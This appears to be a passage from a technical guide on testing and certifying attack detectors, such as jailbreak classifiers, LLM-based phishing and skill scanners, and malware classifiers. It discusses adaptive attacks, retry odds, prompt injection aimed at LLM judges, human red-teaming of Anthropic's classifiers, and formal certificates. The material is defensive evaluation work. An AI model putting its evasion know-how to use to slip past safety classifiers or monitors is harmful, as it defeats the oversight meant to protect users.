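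A team can still use p-values to detect that something has changed. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compare a stream of attack prompts with several known attack methods. Their detector, Persist-3, uses the target model's internal activity to compute a p-value for each prompt against each method, then averages −log p over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm if no known method fits for three steps in a row.

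Persist-3 detected 45.8% of unseen attack sources, while a version that used the whole history of the stream detected 64.8%. Adding either version to an existing guard stopped 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. The p-value guarantee covers one prompt at a time. It doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm at some point in a long stream, partly because every p-value uses the same calibration data.

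Transcend, an earlier system for malware classifiers, uses the failure of exchangeability in a similar way. It compares a new program with earlier examples of the class that the classifier chose, and rejects the classifier's decision if the p-value is too low. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) criticises the first evaluation of this method, which simulated change over time by merging two malware datasets, so the method could score well by using shortcuts. The later study instead tested Android apps from a single repository in chronological order.

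Rejection lets the team examine unfamiliar programs before trusting a verdict, but it adds manual work. It also doesn't catch malware that closely resembles the legitimate apps in the calibration data, because such malware gets an ordinary p-value and the classifier's "benign" verdict stands.

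## How is a detector tested against an adversary who adapts?

Attackers can see which of their messages get through, change the ones that don't, and try again. A detector's recall on attacks collected last year is therefore a poor guide to its recall on attacks written to evade it. To measure recall on evasive attacks, the tester has to attack the detector, within limits stated in the test report.

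### The average attack and the best attack

Recall on a fixed set of attacks is the average of r(x), the probability that the detector flags x. But an attacker can choose what to send. If A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker could send instead, then

recall under attack = average over x of the lowest r(x′) for any x′ in A(x)

Suppose an attacker can word a phishing email in 100 ways, and the filter always catches all but one of them. Its recall is 99% on wordings chosen at random, but 0% against an attacker who finds the one it misses and keeps using it.

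Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

A(x) is usually too large to check completely, so the tester searches it for the best attack. The result is only an upper limit on recall under attack (a robustness certificate gives a lower limit), because a better search might find a version that the detector flags even less often. A weak search therefore makes a detector look strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with attacks adapted to each one, and none proved robust.

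### What the attacker knows and may change

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can refute a claim that a detector is robust, because its developers can always reply that a successful attack was outside the rules. A threat model for a phishing filter might look like this:

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | get a phishing email into an employee's inbox |
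| Knowledge | the model, prompt and threshold, but not the random seed |
| Permitted changes | wording, layout and sender name, as long as the email still leads to the fake login page |
| Queries | 1,000 trial emails, each of which returns only "delivered" or "blocked" |

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the whole detector works, apart from a small secret. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and impossible to work out by querying the detector. A new random number for each input qualifies. A hidden prompt may not qualify, because language models sometimes reveal information that should stay secret, as the secret-key experiments by Evertz and colleagues showed. The team could replace a leaked prompt, but would then have to measure the detector's error rates again.

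Research on images usually limits the attacker to small changes, so that a picture of a cat still looks like a cat. Size matters much less for malware. An attacker can rewrite most of a program as long as it still does its damage. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four things that a test on real objects such as programs has to specify:

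- **Available transformations:** which changes the attacker can make automatically, for example adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics:** what must still work afterwards. No general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the tester runs both through a set of automated tests.
- **Plausibility:** whether the result would look genuine to a person who inspects it.
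- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the change survives ordinary clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

These conditions rule out many attacks that work only in theory. A malware classifier usually converts a program into a list of numbers. A tester can easily find a list that the classifier labels benign, but there may be no working program that produces it. Pierazzi and colleagues also criticise an earlier attack that made an Android app request extra permissions, because a defender could find and delete the permissions that the app never uses.

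Phishing tests need the same care. If a rewritten email no longer contains the phishing link, the filter is right to let it through, and counting it as a successful attack would make the filter look worse than it is.

### Rules for a sound test

Carlini and colleagues' main rule is that the tester must design attacks for the particular detector. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them against other defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) adds that nobody can automate this work, since no single strategy suits every defence. The team also has to finish the detector before the test. If it later changes the prompt or the threshold, it must give the attacker another chance to attack.

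The report should state the budget, meaning how many attempts, queries or hours the attacker had. One useful check is to double the budget. If attack success rises, the search had not finished, and the first figure was too favourable to the detector. Another check is to remove all limits on what the attacker may change. If success then stays below 100%, something is wrong with the attack, because the attacker could at least replace the phishing email with a real newsletter.

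Evaluators should combine the results of different attacks input by input. Suppose two attacks each get 30% of the test emails past the filter, with no overlap between the two sets. An attacker who tries both succeeds on 60% of the emails, but a report that gives only the best single attack shows 30%.

An evaluation should report the detector's error rate on legitimate inputs alongside the attack success rate, with both measured at the same threshold and on the same version of the detector. A filter that blocks every email has an attack success rate of zero, but it also blocks all legitimate email. For detectors with an adjustable threshold, Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve that shows how much each threshold reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

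Recent papers follow these rules to different degrees. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only results against attackers who know the defence, except for one defence that, as the paper acknowledges, the researchers could not attack this way within their budget. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tests language models that grade other models' answers, and states that it leaves out attackers who know the defence or adapt during a conversation.

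*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a 94% defence rate on a fixed set of attacks and gives separate results for adaptive attackers with different amounts of information. Each attacker had a budget of 10 and faced only 30 scenarios, so these results are imprecise.

### Detectors with random verdicts

Randomness can mislead the tester as well as the attacker. If a detector flags one wording of an email in 60% of runs and another in 40%, a tester who runs each once will see the second wording do better at evading detection only 36% of the time. It will do worse 16% of the time and tie otherwise. A search that relies on single runs will often go in the wrong direction, fail, and make the detector seem robust. With 25 runs of each wording, the tester would rank them correctly about 90% of the time.

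Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified this problem in image classifiers that randomly alter the picture or the network on each run. They addressed it by averaging over repeated random draws at every step of the search. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the randomness to a single value. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.

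Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a misleading test. One is that random guessing finds successful attacks when a more powerful method does not. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the signs don't cover every case, so passing all five checks does not prove robustness.

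The tester also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. One strict rule that Athalye and colleagues used required an attack to fool the classifier ten times out of ten. An email that a detector flags in 20% of runs would meet that rule only 11% of the time, yet an attacker who sent it ten times would almost certainly get at least one copy through. Reporting r(x′) for the altered email avoids having to choose a rule.

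That estimate needs fresh runs, just as a prompt picked from many needs fresh test examples. If a tester runs each of 100 wordings five times, and the detector flags each wording half the time, about three wordings will go unflagged in all five runs by chance.

### Trying again

If a detector misses each attack attempt independently with probability m, an attacker who makes k attempts gets at least one through with probability 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. With a 5% miss rate, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. To keep that chance below 5%, the detector could miss no more than about 0.26% of attempts.

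The 64% figure applies when every malicious email has the same chance of getting through on each run. The table shows four detectors that each miss 5% of malicious emails on a single attempt. In every case, the attacker sends 20 identical copies of an email, and the detector's runs on a given email are independent.

| How the misses are spread | Success within 20 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| The detector misses every email 5% of the time | 64% |
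| It misses half of the emails 10% of the time and never misses the others | 44% |
| It misses one email in ten half of the time and never misses the others | 10% |
| It always misses one email in 20 and never misses the others | 5% |

Recall is 95% in every row, so a test can tell these detectors apart only if it runs each one on the same emails more than once.

The detector in the last row always gives the same email the same verdict, so an attacker whose email is blocked has to change it. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of being missed, the chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts would return to 64%. Similar wordings probably tend to get the same verdict, which would lower that chance. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may improve. If the chance of a miss rose from 5% to 10% after the fifth attempt, the chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts would be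 84%.

A rate limit helps by reducing k. If the mail server blocks a sender after three flagged emails, the attacker's chance falls to 14%. Someone with 20 accounts would still have 60 attempts and a 95% chance, so the server also needs to recognise similar messages from different senders. If honest users send 50 emails a day, the limit would also block about 1.4% of them each day, assuming a 1% false positive rate and independent errors.

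Flagged attempts also serve as warnings. If the detector has a 5% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker triggers 19 alerts on average before the first success, which gives the security team time to respond if it reads them.

### A detector that reads the attacker's text

A language model used as a detector receives its instructions and the suspicious email as one sequence of tokens. The attacker who wrote the email can address sentences in it to the detector. An ordinary classifier can also misclassify such an email, but it has no instructions for the email to contradict.

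A test should therefore include attacks that contain text meant to influence the verdict. To check whether the instructions in that text matter, the tester can replace them with neutral text of the same length in the same place. If recall falls equally in both cases, the added length probably caused the drop. The legitimate test emails should also include such instructions, because a security newsletter may quote a prompt injection to explain it.

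The parser needs its own tests, because a parser that searches the whole answer for the word SAFE may find it in a passage the model quoted from the input. For an agent, the attacker's text can also arrive through files, web pages and tool results, so the threat model has to specify which of these the attacker controls.

### Changes that should not matter

An invariance test changes an input without changing its meaning and checks that the detector gives the same verdict. It needs no new labels, because a vulnerable function is still vulnerable after someone renames its variables. Software engineers call the broader approach metamorphic testing.

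The hard part is making sure that the altered code still does the same thing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study showing that many publicly shared code transformations change what the code does. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), researchers took small self-contained programs, marked the lines that cause each vulnerability, and applied 26 kinds of change to the rest of the code. They then compiled the results and checked them by hand, which left 100 altered programs.

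Even trivial edits are useful for testing a detector. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) adds comments, spaces, line breaks and code that can never run, which makes its test set seven times as large.

In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most models did worse, by varying amounts, after four kinds of code rewriting, such as reversing a comparison. *LLMxCPG* (2025) reports that rewriting code from the PrimeVul dataset lowered the detector's precision but raised its recall, so measuring recall alone would have shown an improvement.

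Current agents have the same weakness. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) applied changes that programmers make in ordinary development, such as replacing a series of branches with a lookup table. Across the agents tested, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, found 63.3% of vulnerabilities in the original code, 49.7% after six standard artificial obfuscations, and 36.8% after the natural changes. The software that made the natural changes had no information about where the vulnerabilities were, and sometimes made them easier to find. An attacker who chose the changes deliberately could probably lower the success rate further.

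If the detector's output is random, the tester should run each version several times and count only differences between versions that exceed the variation between identical runs. The tester also has to measure accuracy, since a detector that calls everything safe passes every invariance test.

Meaning is harder to check in prompts than in code. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) translated, paraphrased and otherwise transformed harmful questions. They kept a version only if an unrestricted model's answer to it had enough in common with the model's answer to the original question. They also set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used transformations absent from the classifiers' training data. A Claude model refused over 95% of held-out attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds using their jailbreak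 dataset, so the 95% may be slightly optimistic. The test set was also fixed, and no attacker adapted it to the finished classifiers.

### Two large human tests at Anthropic

Anthropic also paid people to attack its classifiers. In the 2025 design, one classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the model's answer as it is written and can stop the answer midway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. They were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer most harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

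Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to all ten of its test questions. It described the system's architecture and told participants which of their answers had passed, giving them more feedback than a real attacker would get. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

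None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Nine answered more than six questions at that level. The best participant answered six questions in full detail across all of their reports combined.

That system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers and a different constitution. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the earlier system, although the paper's abstract gives them close to the 0.38%. The practical version passed its tests, but they were all automated. The 0.38% is about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%.

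The human test exposed problems unrelated to the classifiers' accuracy. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grader, for example with very long answers that earned points but were of little use to a real attacker.

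*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity, screens every conversation with almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, and the system combines the two scores. Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the system. The table compares it with three earlier systems. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

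| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is large and convincing. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards between campaigns, and the systems protected different Claude models.

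Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025. The improvement is much smaller when measured against their own version of the previous generation, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Two of the systems in the table refused less than the new one.

A low number of vulnerabilities per attempt also offers limited reassurance, since thousands of people can copy a method that one person finds. No participant found a method that got either of the last two systems in the table to answer all eight questions. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

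## What can be proved about a detector?

Attack tests give an upper bound on a detector's recall under attack, and certificates give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that a defined set of changes to the input cannot change the verdict, though some certificates hold only with a stated confidence. For a small neural network, software can derive the proof from the network's weights. For larger models, most of the proofs below rely on components outside the model, such as a vote over altered copies of the input or a rule that the model can't override.

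### A network with two neurons

Suppose a malware classifier measures two features of a file, x₁ and x₂, and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 1

The detector flags a file if its score is above 0. One malicious file has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, which gives a score of 3. An attacker can change each feature by up to 1. The property to prove is that the score stays above 0 for every x₁ from 1 to 3 and every x₂ from 0 to 2.

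The simplest method calculates an interval for each neuron. Over this range, x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 5, so h₁ does too. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 3, h₂ lies between 0 and 3. The score is therefore at least 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which is too low to prove the property. This bound is loose because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 3.

Linear relaxation avoids some of this looseness by writing the bound in terms of the inputs. For z between −1 and 3, max(0, z) never exceeds the straight line 0.75z + 0.75. Replacing h₂ with that line gives

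score ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75 + 1 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.25

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals 0.5, so the property holds.

If the threshold were 0.75 instead of 0, this bound would also be too loose, and the tool would have to split the problem into cases. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is 2x₂ + 1, which is at least 1. Otherwise h₂ is 0 and the score is above 3. The true minimum is therefore 1. Splitting gives exact answers, but each neuron that can be on or off doubles the number of cases. Because 50 such neurons give about 10¹⁵ cases, the best tools split only where their bounds are too loose.

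### Verified malware classifiers

*Case Study* (Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) verified small classifiers trained on BODMAS, a dataset that describes each program by 2,381 features. The simplest classifier was linear, the largest had 16 hidden neurons, and all were about 99% accurate. For each of 100 files, the study let the features change by a small fraction of their range. The table gives the share of files that a classifier labelled correctly and for which the tool nnenum proved that no allowed change alters the verdict.

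| Features that may change | Largest change, as a share of the feature's range | Linear classifier | 16 hidden neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 2,381 | 0.01% | 94% | 100% |
| All 2,381 | 0.1% | 19% | 34% |
| Continuous and discrete | 0.1% | 96% | 100% |
| Discrete only | 1% | 68% | 92% |
| Continuous only | 10% | 56% | 82% |

A second tool, NNV, used only relaxations in this study and proved 27% in the case where nnenum proved 34%. Some of NNV's missing certificates therefore result from loose bounds rather than weaknesses in the detector.

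Robinette and colleagues point out that many of the allowed changes are meaningless. A program either has a debug section or doesn't, so a 0.1% change to that feature corresponds to no real file. They conclude that the choice of features matters a great deal. But allowing only continuous and discrete features to change also cut the number of features that could change from 2,381 to 39, which by itself makes the property easier to prove.

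The percentages are also hard to translate into edits. For a feature that ranges from 3 to 567, an allowance of 0.1% is a change of at most 0.56. If the feature is a count, the certificate covers no actual change to it. Other features have ranges in the billions, so the same allowance covers changes of millions. About 57 of the 100 files were benign, and a security team would want a separate figure for malware.

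The largest of these classifiers had about 38,000 parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest whose malware benchmark has networks with up to 1.5 million parameters. None of the contest's 30 benchmarks is about network intrusion. In the main track, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. That rate isn't a reliable guide to results on a team's own detector, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose the networks, properties and time limits.

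The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A guard model with 8 billion parameters is 58 times as large. The classifier's 18 problems ranged from changing one pixel to changing every value in the image, and the tools may not have solved any of them. Guard models are also transformers, and the contest's benchmark for small vision transformers used networks with at most 76,000 parameters.

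Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can reduce its accuracy. In one benchmark, a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 per pixel correctly labelled 83.5% of unaltered test images, while one trained for 8/255 correctly labelled 57.2%.

### Scores that added content cannot lower

Malware authors can usually add harmless code or text to a program without breaking it, but some detector designs make it easy to prove that this won't help the program evade detection. Suppose a classifier's features are all counts, such as the number of calls to suspicious functions, and none of its weights are negative. Adding content can't lower a count, and a higher count can't lower the score. If this classifier, which is called monotonic, flags a program, it will therefore flag every version with added content.

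Monotonic networks are also simple to verify. The lowest score over a range occurs where every feature has its lowest value, so one calculation replaces all the splitting. The two-neuron network is monotonic over the range in the example, and its minimum of 1 is at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Positive weights guarantee monotonicity but are not required for it, so checking the weights' signs would have missed this case, in which h₂ has a weight of −1.

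The drawback is that a monotonic classifier can't treat anything in a file as evidence that the file is benign. A backup program and a piece of ransomware may both open thousands of files and encrypt them. An ordinary classifier can learn that a settings menu and help pages suggest a legitimate product, but a monotonic one can't lower the score for them, since an attacker could add them too. It will therefore either flag more legitimate programs or need a higher threshold, which lowers recall.

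The proof also fails if any feature can decrease when content is added, as averages, proportions and a file's entropy (one of the BODMAS features) can. A size limit also breaks the guarantee, because added content can push the malicious part beyond the point where the detector stops reading. Even without these faults, the property covers only additions, so an attacker can still lower the score by replacing a suspicious function call with an equivalent one.

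### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing produces certificates without any analysis of the model's weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classify each copy, and return the most common answer. If the winning class has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy, where p is above one half, the answer cannot change for any input within a distance of

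R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Distance here means the square root of the sum of squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof considers the worst case among all models that give the winning class probability p. In that case, the boundary between the classes is straight and at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the input a distance d towards the boundary lowers the winning class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The probability is at least this high for any other model with the same p, so the proof requires no other facts about the model.

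Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the detector estimates it from votes. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies of a file get the verdict "malicious". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least

0.001^(1/1000) = 0.9931

and the radius is 0.5 × 2.46, or about 1.23. This covers a change of just under 1.23 in one feature, or just under 0.123 in each of 100 features. If ten of the 1,000 votes had gone the other way, the radius would be about 0.99. With 100,000 unanimous votes it would be 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation extends the radius by only 55%.

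Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 votes per certificate, which took 110 seconds for each image from the large ImageNet collection. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The certificate applies to the vote, so a team that tests the vote but deploys a single run of the model has no guarantee. A deployed detector can use fewer votes than a certificate needs, but it must then abstain when the result is too close. With 100 votes, one of the ImageNet classifiers abstained on 12% of images. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can cause abstentions by pushing the vote towards a tie. If the detector lets those inputs through, the attacker has succeeded without changing the winning class.

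The theorem holds for any model, including one with random verdicts, so it also covers diffusion classifiers. These add noise to an input, measure how well a diffusion model removes it under each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest error. Certifying them by voting takes a lot of computation. If one verdict takes 100 runs of the network, 1,000 votes take 100,000 runs. Later work that Cohen and colleagues cite allows scores in place of votes. If a score between 0 and 1 averages at least p over the noisy copies, the average stays above one half within the same radius. A diffusion classifier that converts its errors into probabilities can use this version, although the average still has to be estimated from samples.

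### Deleting bytes and erasing words

Gaussian noise makes little sense for programs and prompts, because they are made of discrete symbols such as bytes and letters. *RS-Del* (2023) instead makes noisy copies by deleting bytes at random, and its certificates cover inserted, deleted and substituted bytes.

A simplified version of the argument shows why this works. Suppose each copy loses each byte with probability q, independently. If an attacker changes k bytes, a random copy will be the same as before whenever all k of them are deleted, which happens with probability qᵏ. The share of "malicious" votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − qᵏ. If q is 99.5% and the original share is at least 99%, the majority survives any change of up to 134 bytes, since

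0.99 − (1 − 0.995¹³⁴) = 0.501

But each copy of a 10,000-byte program then keeps only about 50 bytes, and the model has to recognise malware from those.

With the malware detector MalConv, *RS-Del* reports certificates of up to 128 bytes without a significant loss of accuracy, though heavier deletion reduced accuracy. For a 10 KB file, a 128-byte certificate covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ different files, but it does not cover a version to which an attacker has appended 200 bytes. The paper also reports better resistance to published attacks that make much larger changes, but this is a test result and not part of the proof.

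For prompts, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposes a method called erase-and-check. Its simplest form protects against an attacker who appends up to d tokens to a harmful request. The detector erases up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

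One of those versions is the original request without the attacker's addition. If the filter flags that request, the detector must flag the altered prompt, whatever tokens the attacker added. The detector's recall against these attacks is therefore at least as high as the filter's recall on the original harmful requests. This proof holds for any filter that always gives the same output for the same input. If the filter's output is random, the detector flags the altered prompt with probability at least r(x), the probability that the filter flags the original request x.

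The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long on arrival:

| Additions covered | Filter runs |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 166,751 |

The paper calls running time the method's main limitation. It also reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as more tokens are erased. "How do I kill a process in Linux?" is harmless, but erasing from the end eventually produces "How do I kill a", which the filter might flag. If each check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a text, running 21 checks per prompt would flag 19% of safe prompts. Real errors on such similar texts are correlated, so the increase would probably be smaller. The certificate doesn't cover paraphrases, because a reworded request isn't the original with tokens added.

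### Sampling from a set of prompts

A team can also certify a detector by sampling. The team defines a distribution of prompts, for example a random harmful request from a list followed by five random words, then draws prompts from it and counts the misses. If 3,000 independent draws produce no misses, the rule of three puts the miss rate on that distribution below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This works for models of any size, including hosted models that can give different verdicts on the same prompt.

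The limit applies to the average over the distribution, which can be very different from the worst case. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible five-word endings. An attacker needs only one that defeats the detector, and a miss rate of 0.1% would allow 10¹⁷ of them to do so every time.

Smoothing also relies on sampling, but it bases its verdict on the average over noisy copies of the input, and the theorem limits how much that average can change when the input changes. For a detector that judges each prompt as it arrives, the average does not limit the worst case in this way.

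Some verification tools also offer sampling for networks too large to analyse exactly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a conformal method in NNV that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. In the 2026 contest, the tool SobolBox reported a property as proved if sampling and searching found no output that violated it. Its developer acknowledges that such results are not sound proofs.

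### Rules that the model cannot overrule

Some guarantees come from the code around the model. In Cisco's skill-scanner, for example, the language model can add findings but can't remove any made by the fixed rules. Yang and colleagues note that the model also can't lower the severity of those findings.

The scanner blocks a skill if any finding has high or critical severity, so every skill the rules would block on their own stays blocked, whatever the model outputs. Text in the skill that causes the model to report that everything is safe can suppress only the model's own findings. For skills the rules block, r(x) is exactly 1, so repeated runs can't change the verdict.

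NVIDIA's skillspector gives no such guarantee, because its model can discard a rule's finding during review. A mistaken or manipulated review can undo a correct block. Yang and colleagues counted 109 cases, across three language models, in which the rules alone blocked a malicious skill but the full system let it through. That is about 8% of the rules' correct blocks.

The guarantee has a price, because a rule's false alarms are as permanent as its correct blocks.

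| Scanner | FPR, rules only | FPR with Qwen3.6 | FPR with DeepSeek-V4 | FPR with GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| skill-scanner | 12.0% | 17.8% | 17.6% | 16.6% |
| skillspector | 17.3% | 7.0% | 10.3% | 22.2% |

Under skill-scanner's merging rule, adding a model can only raise the false positive rate (FPR) or leave it unchanged. Under skillspector's rule, a model can also remove findings, and two of the three models reduced the FPR substantially. The third, GPT-5.4, added more false alarms than it removed, so letting a model remove findings doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms.

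A team could get most of both benefits by protecting only its most precise rules from review. ClawHub's own rules would be candidates, since they blocked none of the 591 benign skills in the test. With 95% confidence, their FPR on similar skills is below about 0.5%. They also caught few malicious skills, so the guarantee would cover only a small set of known attacks, but it would add almost no false positives.

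The proof depends on the scanner's settings. Cisco offers an optional "meta" analyser that filters false positives from all findings, and recommends using it with the language model. If that filter can discard a rule's finding, the guarantee doesn't hold while the filter is on. The rules must also run to completion on every skill, so a timeout or an unreadable file must block the skill. A team can check these conditions by reading the code and testing each failure, which is far easier than proving anything about the language model.

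### From the proof to the real detector

A proof can be wrong because the tool that produced it has a fault. In the 2026 contest, the winning tool gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers, and an early prototype gave 955. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would like tools to eventually produce proofs that can be checked. This seems increasingly important because the second-placed tool was written over two months with the coding agent Claude Code, although it had no recorded errors.

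Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. The proven margin of 0.5 in the two-neuron example is far larger than any rounding error, but a margin of 0.00001 might not be, especially if the detector runs in a 16-bit format.

The verified part may be only a small piece of the detector. In one benchmark from the contest, a language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers. A proof covers how the small network classifies every point in the box, but another rewording may fall outside it, and the language model itself is unverified. Malware classifiers have the same gap between the file and its features.

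The team should report an FPR alongside certified recall, as it should for recall in an attack test, and should measure that FPR with the same voting or erasing switched on.

Teams can check whether the certified changes resemble real ones. For a malware detector, they could collect successive versions of the same malicious program and count how many differ by no more than 128 bytes. If most differ by thousands, the certificate is still correct but covers few of the changes attackers make.

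No such check can prove that every input with a given property is malicious or that every one is harmless. If a team proves that the detector allows the invoice email from the first section and all small variations of it, the proof also guarantees that the detector will miss an impostor who sends that email. Similarly, the merging rule guarantees that a rule's block will stand, but not that the rule was right or that any rule will match the next attack. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* documentation states that the tool "does not certify security" and that a scan with no findings doesn't mean there is no risk.
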